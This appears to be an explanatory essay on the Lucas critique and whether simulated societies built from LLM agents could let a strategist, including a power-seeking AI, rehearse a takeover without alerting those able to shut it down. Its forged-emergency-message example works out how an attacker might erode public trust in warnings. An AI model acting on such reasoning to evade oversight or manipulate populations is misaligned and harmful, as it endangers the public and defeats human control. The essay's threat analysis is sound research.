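# The Lucas Critique and Strategies Rehearsed in Simulated Societies

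## Simulated societies and the case against trusting them

A simulated society is a computer model of many interacting people or institutions, built to show how they would respond to some action. Planners in transport, public health and economics have used such models for decades. A planner can also use one to rehearse a strategy by running it in the simulation, scoring the result, revising the strategy and running it again before it affects anyone real. Every rehearsal has a strategist, the human or AI who plans and acts, and a target, the people or institutions the strategist acts on.

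The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976, is a reason to distrust the results of simulated societies. It holds that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their decision rules when policy changes. A model fitted to past behavior describes how people acted before they encountered the strategy being rehearsed. Economists have argued for half a century over how much this matters in practice. The question now bears on AI, since an AI system that sought power would have to foresee how people would resist it.

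### From hand-written rules to language models

In the older kind of model, a programmer writes each agent's rule by hand. The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous one in 1971, in which a household moves when too few of its neighbors belong to its own group. That rule alone is enough to sort a mixed town into separate districts. Anyone can read the rule and argue with it, but the agents can do only what it provides for. Households in Schelling's model can't respond in other ways, such as suing a landlord or starting a petition.

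LLM agents remove that restriction. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing, and an LLM agent is a simulated person whose words and choices the model produces from a description of that person. The description may be a single line giving age, sex and ethnicity, or it may be long. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that favors the method, describes a project that simulated 1,052 Americans by putting the transcript of a one- to two-hour interview with each person into the corresponding agent's instructions. Other groups train the model further on the recorded choices of people in psychology experiments. Nobody has to write a rule for petitions, because the text the model learned from is full of them. Researchers still have to test whether an LLM agent would start a petition when a real person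 would, and *Position* lists accuracy outside already-studied conditions among five challenges the field has yet to meet.

Both kinds of model need calibration, which means adjusting them until they reproduce recorded behavior. With hand-written rules, the modeler changes numbers, such as the share of neighbors at which a household moves. With LLM agents, the fitting happens in the model's training text, the personal descriptions and the mix of people in the population. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) points out that most projects fit their simulated people to response patterns that researchers have already observed. This can miss rare behavior with large consequences, which is a particular concern for strategists because general strikes, mutinies and emergency laws are all rare.

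### A rehearsal from 1960

In 1959 Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation, and the next year its scientists simulated the American electorate for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. To build the simulated population, the team, led by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952 and sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters, according to an article by the historian Jill Lepore excerpted in Bunk. The surveys covered more than 100,000 voters, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018).

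The simulated voters were equations that the team calibrated on earlier elections. *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal, notes that the equation for Protestant Republicans used 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower won by a landslide, as its base year, and so had a built-in bias toward Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent.

The team then ran the simulation for the campaign, which wanted to know how much Kennedy's Catholicism would hurt him. One option was for him to confront the issue directly, and the team scored it in electoral votes. Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), a blog essay on the company, reports the forecast that eleven states with 122 votes would move away from Kennedy and six states with 132 would move to him, a net gain of ten. The six gained states averaged 22 votes each, so an error about one state of that size would have turned this thin gain into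 a loss.

The evidence for the last step, revision, is weak. Kennedy spoke about his faith to ministers in Houston less than three weeks after his brother and campaign manager, Robert, received the report. Chicago Boyz finds it unclear how much the study influenced the campaign's decisions, though the company claimed to have helped Kennedy win, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*.

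Simulmatics did account for one sort of reaction. It told the campaign that bitter anti-Catholicism would drive Catholics, and others who resented open prejudice, toward Kennedy. It did not need to account for voters' reaction to Simulmatics itself, because they had not heard of it. After Kennedy won, the "People Machine" became public and met what Spicer (2020), in *The People Machine*, calls "near universal condemnation". The campaign is therefore, at best, evidence about rehearsing an open appeal to voters who did not know about the simulation, and a strategy that people notice and resent is harder to rehearse.

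The company later took on harder cases. In most years it earned income from the US Defense Department, for work that included counterinsurgency in Latin America and Vietnam and scanning local media for signs of coming revolution. It lasted about ten years, and Spicer thinks its conclusions were probably of little use in changing behavior. Others kept pursuing the same ambition after it closed. In *SimPolitics*, McKelvey (2026) calls the outlook behind such projects the "computational imaginary" of American politics. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book covers the 1960s to the late 1980s and includes simulations for winning campaigns and predicting coups.

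### From 25 agents to 8.3 billion personas

LLM agents entered this history in 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google put 25 of them in a pixel-art town called Smallville. Each agent had a memory and a character and could plan its day. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, recounts that when one agent planned a party, word spread, and others rearranged their schedules and decided whether to go. A later experiment, Project Sid, put more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft for twelve days, and they developed structures resembling an economy, a religion and a body of law.

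Park then founded a company, Simile, with the computer scientists Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. It launched in February 2026 with $100 million and a model reportedly trained on interviews with hundreds of people. Executives can use the model to prepare for calls with stock analysts, and Park said it correctly forecast eight out of ten analyst questions on one simulated call (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By July, Simile's investors valued it at $2 billion, according to *The Human Layer of AI* by Bain Capital Ventures, one of those investors. A rival, Aaru, valued at nearly $1 billion, assembles its populations faster, from public and licensed data. Huxiu credits Aaru with closely reproducing a complex survey by the accounting firm EY in a single day, but cites Aaru's wrong forecast of the 2024 US election as proof that reproducing the past is different from predicting the future.

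*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest population, with 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive. The records use a scheme of 1,290 traits that range from age bracket to tolerance for risk. Most records are synthetic. The team draws their traits from linked probabilities, so that a persona's first language and region affect how well it is likely to speak English, and then calibrates the population toward real demographic distributions. This calibration addresses who people are, but leaves what they would do to the language model.

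MatrAIx's home page, *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents*, displays a "live population" of 8.3 billion, but a record becomes an agent only when someone pairs it with a model, and Li and colleagues ran only 18,189 trials on eight tasks. In a controlled study of 400 further trials, agents showed or held back a behavior as their description required 91.5% of the time. This measures how closely agents follow their descriptions, but a real person who fits the same description might act differently. The trials cover surveys, chatbots, websites and apps, and keep the product under test fixed while varying the simulated users. Each user's traits also stay fixed, though Xiaomin Li, one of the project's founders, told Huxiu that a new version will let traits change, including after major events.

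*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a system from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to what a strategist needs. It lets policymakers intervene in a running simulation of LLM agents, look at individual agents' reasons and compare the resulting branches, so they can run, score and revise in one sitting.

### What rehearsal would be worth to an AI seeking power

Companies rehearse because trials on real people are slow and expensive. An AI system attempting a takeover, meaning an attempt to take control from governments and the public, would have a stronger reason, because a clumsy attempt on a real society would warn the people able to shut it down. The AI could practice breaking into a program on a private copy and fail many times unnoticed, but there is no private copy of a parliament or an electorate. Yet its plan would depend on how officials, soldiers, companies and ordinary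 citizens responded, and a simulated society looks like the only place where it could learn this unnoticed. The AI could then make its first real move after a great deal of practice, unless the simulation had misled it, in which case it would face the hardest part of its problem unprepared and perhaps overconfident.

Defenders can use the same tools. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park hopes for a "CERN of human society" that could model bank runs or the early signals of a collapsing democracy. A model that could identify those signals would also help someone who wanted a democracy to collapse, by showing which pressures cause collapse and which signals to hide.

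In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make this dual use one of their two main worries. A simulation of the crowd at a large event can improve the evacuation plan or help an attacker do the most harm. A simulation of immigrant communities can guide support with housing and health care or help nativist leaders find the most effective way to deport them. More generally, they fear that such models will refine "mechanisms for manipulation and social control". Their other worry is validity. If nobody adopts a policy, its effects can't be observed, so the usual measure of a model's accuracy is unavailable.

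These two worries are in tension, because a simulation that is wrong about people makes a poor weapon. How much its errors matter depends on how it is used. A crowd with no warning of an attack will probably behave much as past crowds did, and the attacker needs the forecast to hold for only a few minutes. Families who face raids month after month change their routines, move, find lawyers and warn each other, so a model fitted to their lives before the first raid becomes inaccurate.

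Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions as a remedy. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or simulate without accountability. The first precondition would require developers to disclose which kinds of adaptive behavior their model leaves out. This is sensible advice for a public agency, but a strategist with a hidden purpose would ignore it, and asking the target to take part would reveal the plan. Controlling access might work better against such a strategist, though the builders currently decide who gets it. MatrAIx has published about a million personas and offers the full collection on request.

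### The argument and its weak points

Stated in premises, the case against trusting a rehearsal runs as follows.

1. Calibration data record choices that people made under the beliefs they held at the time.
2. What people do depends partly on what they believe others are doing to them, and why.
3. When the target notices a strategy, those beliefs change.
4. A strategy that threatens something the target values will usually attract notice before it is complete.
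5. Therefore the rehearsal forecasts the behavior of people who have not noticed, and it fails once they have, which is when the strategist most needs it.

The target's reaction function, R(a, b), gives its behavior when the strategist takes action a and the target holds beliefs b. The calibration data come from a time when beliefs were b₀, so the rehearsal computes R(a, b₀). In the real world, the action changes beliefs to b₁, so the strategist gets R(a, b₁). The rehearsal's error is the difference between the two. It is zero if nobody notices the action, or if noticing it doesn't change what people want or are able to do.

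Revising the plan can enlarge this error. Each round keeps the version that scores best against unsuspecting people, which will often be the one that depends most on their not suspecting. Longer rehearsal may therefore improve a plan's results in the simulation while making it more likely to fail in the real world.

However, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. They show that behavior may change, but not how much or in which direction. People who notice a powerful opponent sometimes give up or join it. The fourth premise has exceptions, as Kennedy's voters show. The first is weaker for LLM agents than for the equations of 1960, because the text a language model is trained on includes accounts of people who discovered frauds, resisted coups and panicked at banks. The data therefore already contain some record of how people behave once they notice what is happening.

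Three views of rehearsal respond to this argument differently. The first holds that the argument is right on the main point: rehearsal misleads because people change their behavior once they notice the strategy. Defenders of the second reply that a good enough model can simulate that change too, by working out b₁ and the target's response to it. The third does not require a lasting forecast, since a fast strategy may finish before the target has adjusted, and a self-correcting one can change as the target responds.

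Which view is right for a given strategy depends on three facts that the premises do not supply. One is how much behavior shifts when policy changes. Economists have tested this, and their results are evidence of how large the error is. Another is whether simulated people react to new situations as real people do. If they clearly do not, the second view is wrong. The last is what people and governments have done when they noticed an attack or manipulation, and how quickly they did it. The third view holds only if they responded more slowly than the strategist could correct its plan.

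## First view: people change once they notice, so the rehearsal misleads

By the early 1970s economists routinely tried out policies on econometric models, large systems of equations estimated from past data. An analyst fed a path of taxes or interest rates into the model, read off the predicted inflation and unemployment, and tried another path. The first view begins with an attack on this way of rehearsing policies for a national economy.

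### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, held that such simulations give "no useful information" about what alternative policies would do. He praised the modelers' short-term forecasts and expected them to improve. His objection concerned how the economy's true structure differs before and after a policy change, so it would stand even if the modelers had measured the economy perfectly.

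He wrote the standard model as one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) stands for outside influences, including whatever the government sets, and ε(t) is a random shock. F is the form of the relationships, and θ is a list of numbers that set their strength, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. The modeler chooses F, estimates θ from past data, and then holds θ fixed while trying different values of x.

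Lucas's target was the fixed θ. Those numbers summarize the decisions of households and firms, who decide with some view of the future in mind. A family spends more of a pay rise that it expects to keep than of a one-time bonus. The share of extra income that families spend therefore depends on how lasting changes in income have usually been, and if the government starts to hand out one-time bonuses, the old share no longer applies. Let λ stand for the policy rule, the regular way in which the government sets x, and η for the random part of policy. The corrected model has two equations:

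x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A change in λ now changes both x and θ, but the simulation includes only the change in x. The omitted change in θ is the gap between R(a, b₀) and R(a, b₁) in other notation.

Lucas found support in the forecasters' habits. They rarely checked their equations against data from 1929 to 1946, they re-estimated them often, and when an equation's recent errors all ran in one direction, they shifted it up or down. If θ were fixed, more data would have reduced the need for these adjustments. If θ drifts, the adjustments make sense, and a model can forecast the next quarter well even though its simulation of a new policy over ten years is worthless. Anyone rehearsing a strategy should therefore take little reassurance from a simulated society that predicts next month's polls correctly, because that accuracy is little evidence of how people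 would respond to something they have never met.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published British figures going back to 1861 that showed wages rising faster when unemployment was low. Later modelers built this pattern into their equations, and it seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Ljungqvist's (2018) encyclopedia entry, *Lucas Critique*, gives this inference as the classic example of the fallacy.

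In Lucas's account, the pattern arises because sellers see their own prices before they see everyone else's. A baker who notices the price of bread rising can't tell at first whether people want more bread, in which case she should bake more, or whether all prices are rising, in which case she has no reason to. She allows for both and bakes somewhat more. Inflation therefore raises output only when it exceeds what sellers expected:

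output above normal = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that people have long expected inflation of 2%. Output is 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in years with none. A modeler who sees only output and inflation will fit the line "output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1", and it will fit perfectly. If the government asks what would happen if it held inflation at 6% for good, the simulation will predict that output would stay 2% above normal every year. That is right for the first year, but once sellers expect 6%, output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%. The "−1" in the modeler's line was −0.5 times the expected inflation rate, so it became −3 when that rate rose from 2% to 6%.

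The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, the slope a equals β × τ²/(σ² + τ²), where β measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If σ² equals τ², a is half of β. If an erratic policy then triples σ², a falls to a quarter of β, because sellers have learned that a rise in their own price usually means a rise in all prices.

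Lucas could cite the inflation under way as he wrote. The estimated curves had roughly predicted its first phase but missed the unfavorable shift that the inflation itself caused.

The omitted reaction can also help the policymaker. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would stimulate business spending, assuming that firms would regard it as permanent. Lucas calculated the effect when firms know that the credit comes and goes, absent for five years on average and then present for one. Firms hurry to invest while the credit lasts, so the effect is about 4.5 times as large as when they think it permanent, though he expected slower adjustment to reduce the figure somewhat. A government that relied on the older estimate would have underestimated how much the credit would stimulate investment.

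### Policies that depend on deception

Lucas discussed manipulation only briefly, and unfavorably. When people understand a new policy in advance, an economist can try to work out how they will adjust. When the policy involves deliberately "fooling" consumers, he thought forecasting was impossible, because the economist no longer knows what people will believe. The effects of a policy made through a series of unannounced decisions are nearly as hard to forecast. People learn of the policy gradually, perhaps noticing only extra noise at first, and their behavior changes in ways that economists can't predict from past data.

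Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must "take the latter into their confidence". An elected government can do this by announcing its rule and keeping to it, but a manipulator who announced the rule would end the manipulation. So the more a strategist has to hide, the less they can use Lucas's own remedy of estimating how θ varies with λ.

A central bank may try to hold interest rates on a chosen path by repeatedly surprising the public in the same direction. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) argues that forward-looking people would notice that the surprises no longer looked random, revise their beliefs about future policy and act differently, so the responses economists had measured after earlier surprises would stop applying. The paper also cites an exception from earlier work by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha.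 If an intervention is modest enough, the public may take a long time to learn that policy has changed, and the old estimates remain usable in the meantime. This exception leaves a real gap in the first view, because a rehearsal could still be a reliable guide to strategies that stay within the normal run of events, though a seizure of power would have to go beyond that at some point.

### Haavelmo's autonomy

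Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. One was Trygve Haavelmo, who credited many of his ideas on the subject to a 1938 memorandum by his fellow Norwegian Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, said that a relationship is more autonomous if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes elsewhere in the system.

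He explained this with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and can drive by that relationship. But the relationship has little autonomy, because a change in any working part can break it. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they hold whatever happens to the car.

Haavelmo's banking example goes further than Lucas in showing that a relationship can fail even when savers and borrowers follow the same rules throughout and nobody notices or resents anything. In his model, prices rise when banks set interest rates so low that firms borrow more than savers deposit. If banks habitually raise rates whenever lending outruns deposits, the records will show prices and interest rates rising together. Someone who concluded that higher rates raise prices might then raise rates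 to push prices up, and would push them down instead. The relationship fails only because it depended on the banks' old habit. Secrecy therefore doesn't make every rehearsal reliable, since a strategist may misread the record of people who never learn that they are a target.

Haavelmo knew of no formal test for identifying which relationships last. Two equations can fit the same data equally well, and choosing between them requires knowing how the system works. In many natural sciences an experimenter can vary one factor at a time, as the University of Oslo's *Main research areas* points out in its account of his work, whereas economists have to separate the effects of many factors that changed together.

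### A worked example: forged official messages

The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Suppose that a strategist can forge emergency messages from the authorities, such as an order to leave a building or stay off the roads. Anyone who obeys a genuine message gains 1, and anyone who obeys a forgery loses L. If someone believes that a share p of the messages are forgeries, obeying is worthwhile when

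(1 − p) × 1 > p × L, which means L < (1 − p)/p

Some people have more to lose than others, so let L vary evenly across the population from 0 to 10. The strategist's simulation uses records from a time when people believed 2% of messages were forgeries.

| Believed share of forgeries | People obey if their L is below | Share who obey | Simulation's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 100% | 100% |
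| 10% | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 2.33 | about 23% | 100% |

The only change in people from one row to the next is that they grow more suspicious. Their preferences stay the same. L is a policy-invariant parameter, a feature of people that doesn't change when the policy they face changes.

A modeler who knew the decision rule would still have trouble. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, the effect it would have if it varied, from its factual influence, the effect it had in a particular set of data. Suspicion has a large potential influence here, but its factual influence is zero because everyone obeys as long as p stays below one in eleven. The record of full obedience at 2% fits any population in which nobody's L reaches 49. At 30%, everyone would still obey if L were 1 for all of them, but only about 6% would if L varied evenly from 0 to 40. The modeler can't use the old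 records to tell these populations from the one in the table.

The example also shows how revision can lead a strategist astray. Suppose the authorities send 98 genuine messages a year, and people's suspicion matches the true share of forgeries. With 2 forgeries a year, the average person obeys both. A strategist who sees full obedience in the simulation will want to send more. If the strategist sends 42, forgeries make up 30% of all messages. The simulation predicts that the average person will obey all 42, but that person actually obeys about 23% of them, or 9.8. Sending even more would not help, because once the number of forgeries, f, exceeds 9.8, the share of people who obey is 9.8/f, and the average person still obeys 9.8 forgeries.

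Below that point the strategist loses nothing, which is a small-scale case of the exception for modest interventions. Above it, people start to ignore genuine messages too. That ruins a plan to move crowds by command, but 77% of people ignoring real warnings would be a success for an attacker who wanted a population to stop listening to its government. A strategist could therefore choose an aim that is helped when people notice.

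The assumption that suspicion matches the facts could be wrong in either direction. People may take months to realize that forgeries have become common, which gives the strategist time and weakens the first view. But the first view is stronger if newspapers expose a single forgery, since that could push suspicion to 30% overnight while the true share is still tiny.

A programmer who gives every simulated citizen the rule "obey official messages" builds this mistake into the simulation. *ADAGE* (2025), which presents a framework for simulations whose agents learn, argues more generally that fixed behavior exposes agent-based models to the Lucas critique. *General Social Agents* (2025) argues, by contrast, that LLM agents are less exposed, "if at all", because they can interpret a new policy and reason about it. Defenders of the second view need to support that claim.

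### Forecasts that change what happens

The people in the forged-message example respond to what the strategist does. Reflexivity is broader, because the members of a social system also respond to beliefs and forecasts about the system. Their responses can make a forecast come true or fail.

The standard illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932, from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is sound until a rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They line up to withdraw their money, and by the next day the rumor is true. By contrast, Merton observed, predictions about Halley's comet don't influence its orbit. A footnote names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior in a way that makes the prophecy fail. Most writers now call it a self-defeating prophecy. Other scholars have rediscovered or renamed Merton's idea several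 times, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), which lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the later names.

Merton's examples involve beliefs that circulate in public, but a strategist keeps the results of a rehearsal private, and people can't respond to a forecast they have never heard. This weakens the argument that rehearsal defeats itself through reflexivity. The argument can still apply if the forecast leaks, or if the target guesses it by asking what a capable opponent would have concluded. A strategist may also publish a forecast on purpose, as someone would who wanted Merton's bank to fail and started the rumor. A rehearsal of that plan that left out the depositors' reaction would wrongly show the bank surviving, because their withdrawals are what make it fail.

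The economist Oskar Morgenstern studied the guessing problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. He took it from a Sherlock Holmes story, retold in Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018). Holmes leaves London by train for Dover, where he can cross to the continent, and his enemy Moriarty follows. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Holmes would like to go to Dover, but Moriarty will expect that, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty will expect that too, so Holmes should go on to Dover after all, and more thinking only adds further steps like these without settling the choice.

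In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave an answer. They scored the outcomes for Moriarty: 100 if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on, since the chase then continues. Let q be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. His expected score is 100q − 50(1 − q) if Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − q) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. The two are equal when q is 0.6, so by going to Dover with 60% probability Moriarty can expect a score of 40 whatever Holmes does. The same calculation for Holmes gives a 60% probability of getting off at Canterbury. If both use these probabilities, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

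This is a tougher obstacle than the one Lucas described. His households try to forecast the government's policy, but they don't care what the government forecasts about them, whereas Holmes's choice depends on what Moriarty forecasts about him. If Holmes rolls dice to decide where to get off the train, even a perfect model of his reasoning would give Moriarty only the odds. If Holmes could run Moriarty's simulation himself, he would get off at a different station from the simulated Holmes. Other situations may have a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after people have responded to it, and the second view depends on finding one.

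The story also gives Holmes advantages that most targets lack. He knows who his enemy is and what each of them can do. A public that hasn't yet identified an attacker can't start the same chain of guesses.

### Adjusting to a rule and fighting an opponent

Lucas's firms and workers adjusted to do as well as they could under new rules. They didn't mind if this made the policy work better, as it did with the temporary tax credit. Adversarial adaptation, by contrast, is a change of behavior meant to defeat someone else's strategy. Both invalidate a forecast based on the old behavior, but adversarial adaptation is harder for a strategist to deal with.

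People who notice a strategy and want it to fail will look for whatever harms it most. The direction of their response is therefore predictable, unlike that of ordinary adjustment, which may help or hinder the strategist. They may choose badly because they panic or guess wrong about who is attacking, but the strategist can't count on that.

The other reason is that opponents invent new responses. In the forged-message example, each person can either obey or ignore a message, and growing suspicion only moves people from obeying to ignoring. A government that discovered the forgeries could also add a code word to genuine messages, send them by a second route, shut down the channel, or let the forgeries continue while it traced the sender. Nobody had a reason to do any of these before the attack, so the calibration data contain no examples from which to estimate their probability.

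Such acts are partly foreseeable, since governments have caught forgers before and a strategist who knows that history would expect code words and traces. But the strategist would struggle to predict which countermeasure this particular government will choose, how soon, and whether it will find a new one. A plan that survives nine likely countermeasures may still fail against the tenth, so a rehearsal of an attack has to account correctly for many more possible responses than a rehearsal of a tax does.

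### Three meanings of "self-undermining"

People who say that rehearsal undermines itself most often mean that the forecast stops being accurate once the target notices the strategy. Seeing the forgeries is enough, even if the target doesn't know that a simulation exists. In this case, the strategist's action changes the target's behavior, and the rehearsal's fault is that it didn't show the change.

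A second meaning is that gathering the data alerts the target before the strategy begins. The forger most needs to know how people behave when they suspect 30% of their messages. The old records don't contain this, and the direct way to find out is to make people that suspicious, which would wreck the plan. A smaller test, such as a few forgeries in one town, is less risky but reveals less. An experiment would let the strategist vary a single factor on purpose, which Haavelmo's economists could not do, but it would risk discovery.

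How much this matters depends on what data the strategist already has. The project that simulated 1,052 Americans had to interview each of them, and people may well ask who is behind an interview. Using public records, old surveys and social media posts wouldn't prompt that question. A strategist might also use evidence from another country where someone else's forgeries came to light, but would have to assume that the two populations would react alike. An AI system trained on a large share of the world's published text would already have much of this material and would need to ask few new questions.

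Finally, a target that knows someone is modeling it can mislead the modeler. An emergency office that suspects an attacker of watching its drills can have its staff obey every unverified message during them, while its real procedure requires a phone call to confirm. The attacker's simulation will then forecast full obedience, but the first real forgery will fail and may expose its sender. More data from the drills would make the attacker more confident without improving the forecast, since the office decides what the data contain. Such deception takes organization and a rough knowledge of what the modeler is watching. An army or a ministry could manage it, but millions of citizens who don't know one another could hardly do so. Forecasts about the general public are therefore safer from this danger than forecasts about the institutions that would lead the resistance.

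### Chaos, a different limit on planning

Some writers on AI reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They argue that great intelligence would not bring reliable long-range control over society because the world is chaotic and hard to predict, whether or not anyone notices a plan.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this case against the prospect of humans losing control to AI. They accept that an AI with long-term goals might exist, but doubt it could beat humans who have the help of other AI systems built for short-term tasks, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They argue that the advantage of superior information processing shrinks as the time horizon grows. In a system with many interacting people, forecasting error rises with time until the best forecaster does no better than a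 rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more valuable than an AI chief executive.

Part of their evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range leadership rewards the ability these tests measure less. The figures are weak evidence about AI. They reflect whom companies choose from a narrow range of human scores, and they can't show what a much larger advantage would achieve. The essay also relied on the fact that in 2022 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but progress since then has made that point out of date.

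They also observe that the chess program AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. A simulated society would allow the same thing. This part of their case therefore fails if the simulation is accurate, and they have to rely on chaos to show that it won't be.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, sets out the chaos argument in more detail. It defines a chaotic system as one in which uncertainty grows exponentially. If a small error e doubles every d days, it takes d × log₂(E/e) days to reach E, the size at which the forecast becomes useless. With a doubling time of two days, making the first measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about twenty days. Weather simulations beat the historical average for about ten days and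 then do worse than it. Single neurons and small networks of them can also behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important human behavior is unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, so their claim about human behavior is a conjecture. Readers of the essay replied that a planner can steer a system it can't predict, which is an argument for the third view.

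Chaos and reflexivity require different evidence and different remedies. A storm doesn't react to its forecast, so keeping the forecast secret makes it no more accurate. Better instruments help a little against chaos, but they would not have helped the forger, whose records of the 2% period were already perfect. In simple chaotic systems the averages often stay predictable when the details don't, so a planner who cares only about the share of people who obey might have little to fear from chaos. Reflexivity changes the average itself. In the forged-message example, everyone follows a simple rule with no chaos in it, and obedience still falls from 100% to 23%. A plan that finished within a day would give chaotic errors little time to grow, but it could still fail that day if someone exposed a forgery.

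## Second view: the change can itself be simulated

Lucas wanted economists to keep using simulation. He wrote in 1980 that one job of theory was to provide artificial economies that could serve as laboratories, where testing a policy would cost far less than in a real country (quoted in Horton, Filippas and Manning, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, 2026). Economists who accepted his critique looked for numbers that a new policy would not change, and computed people's behavior from those.

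### Building on what stays the same

A modeler who follows this remedy writes down what people want, what they can do and how they form beliefs. The computer then calculates their behavior by finding the choice that best serves each person's goals. When policy changes, people's options and beliefs change, and the computer recalculates their behavior. The goals are policy-invariant parameters, and ideally so is the rule by which people revise their beliefs.

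In the forged-message example, the modeler would replace the rule "obey official messages" with each citizen's loss L from obeying a forgery, and let suspicion track the true share of forgeries. In the simulation, obedience would then fall as forgeries spread, even without data from the suspicious period. The old records don't show how L varies, so the modeler would need another source, perhaps asking people how much they would lose from a needless evacuation.

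Epidemics provide a real example of choosing a better parameter. The basic reproduction number is the number of people one infected person directly infects, so it depends on both how infectious the virus is and how often people meet. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this number can't show which of the two is driving an outbreak. A lockdown changes how often people meet but not how infectious the virus is. A model that separates the two can therefore keep the same value for infectiousness when the policy changes.

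Beliefs are harder to simulate. Many economists adopted rational expectations, John Muth's 1961 assumption that people's forecasts agree on average with those of the model itself. This makes the model circular, because behavior depends on forecasts that must match the behavior. A solution exists only if some forecast comes true once people act on it. Muth built on two 1954 proofs that such forecasts can exist, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), though two of the three economists behind those proofs had a low opinion of rational expectations. The assumption also creates a problem for a manipulator, because it rules out the lasting mistakes that deception depends on.

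### A forecast that survives its own publication

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast would be self-defeating because people would react to it. If the forecaster corrected for their reaction, people would react to the new forecast, and the corrections would never end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that a correct public forecast can still exist. Herbert Simon reached the same result that year for elections, where some voters join the predicted winner and others rally to the predicted loser.

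Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain Simon's argument with a drawing in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work. The drawing is a square whose horizontal axis is the forecast and whose vertical axis is the outcome, both running from 0 to 1. The reaction function R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and the diagonal marks the points where forecast and outcome agree. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the outcome can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve drawn without lifting the pencil must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. The argument needs only that the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and that R has no jumps. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends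 it to many variables.

Strategists rarely publish forecasts, but the same mathematics applies when a forecast shapes an action and people respond to the action. A forger who expects high obedience sends many forgeries, which lowers obedience. At a fixed point, the forger's forecast is still right after people have adjusted to the number of forgeries it prompted.

### Looking for the fixed point by recalibration

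Suppose that a city announces each evening the share p of commuters it expects to take the bridge instead of the tunnel the next morning. Some people avoid the bridge when the city expects a crowd there. If the share who actually take the bridge is R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, a forecast of nobody brings 70% of commuters to the bridge, and a forecast of everybody brings 30%. The forecast is correct at the fixed point, where p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5.

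Now suppose that commuters react more strongly, with R(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, limited to values between 0 and 1. The fixed point is again 0.5. The table shows what happens if the city first forecasts 60% and then recalibrates every day by announcing the share it saw that morning.

| Day | Forecast when R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p | Forecast when R(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 46% | 35% |
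| 3 | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 49.9% | 0% |

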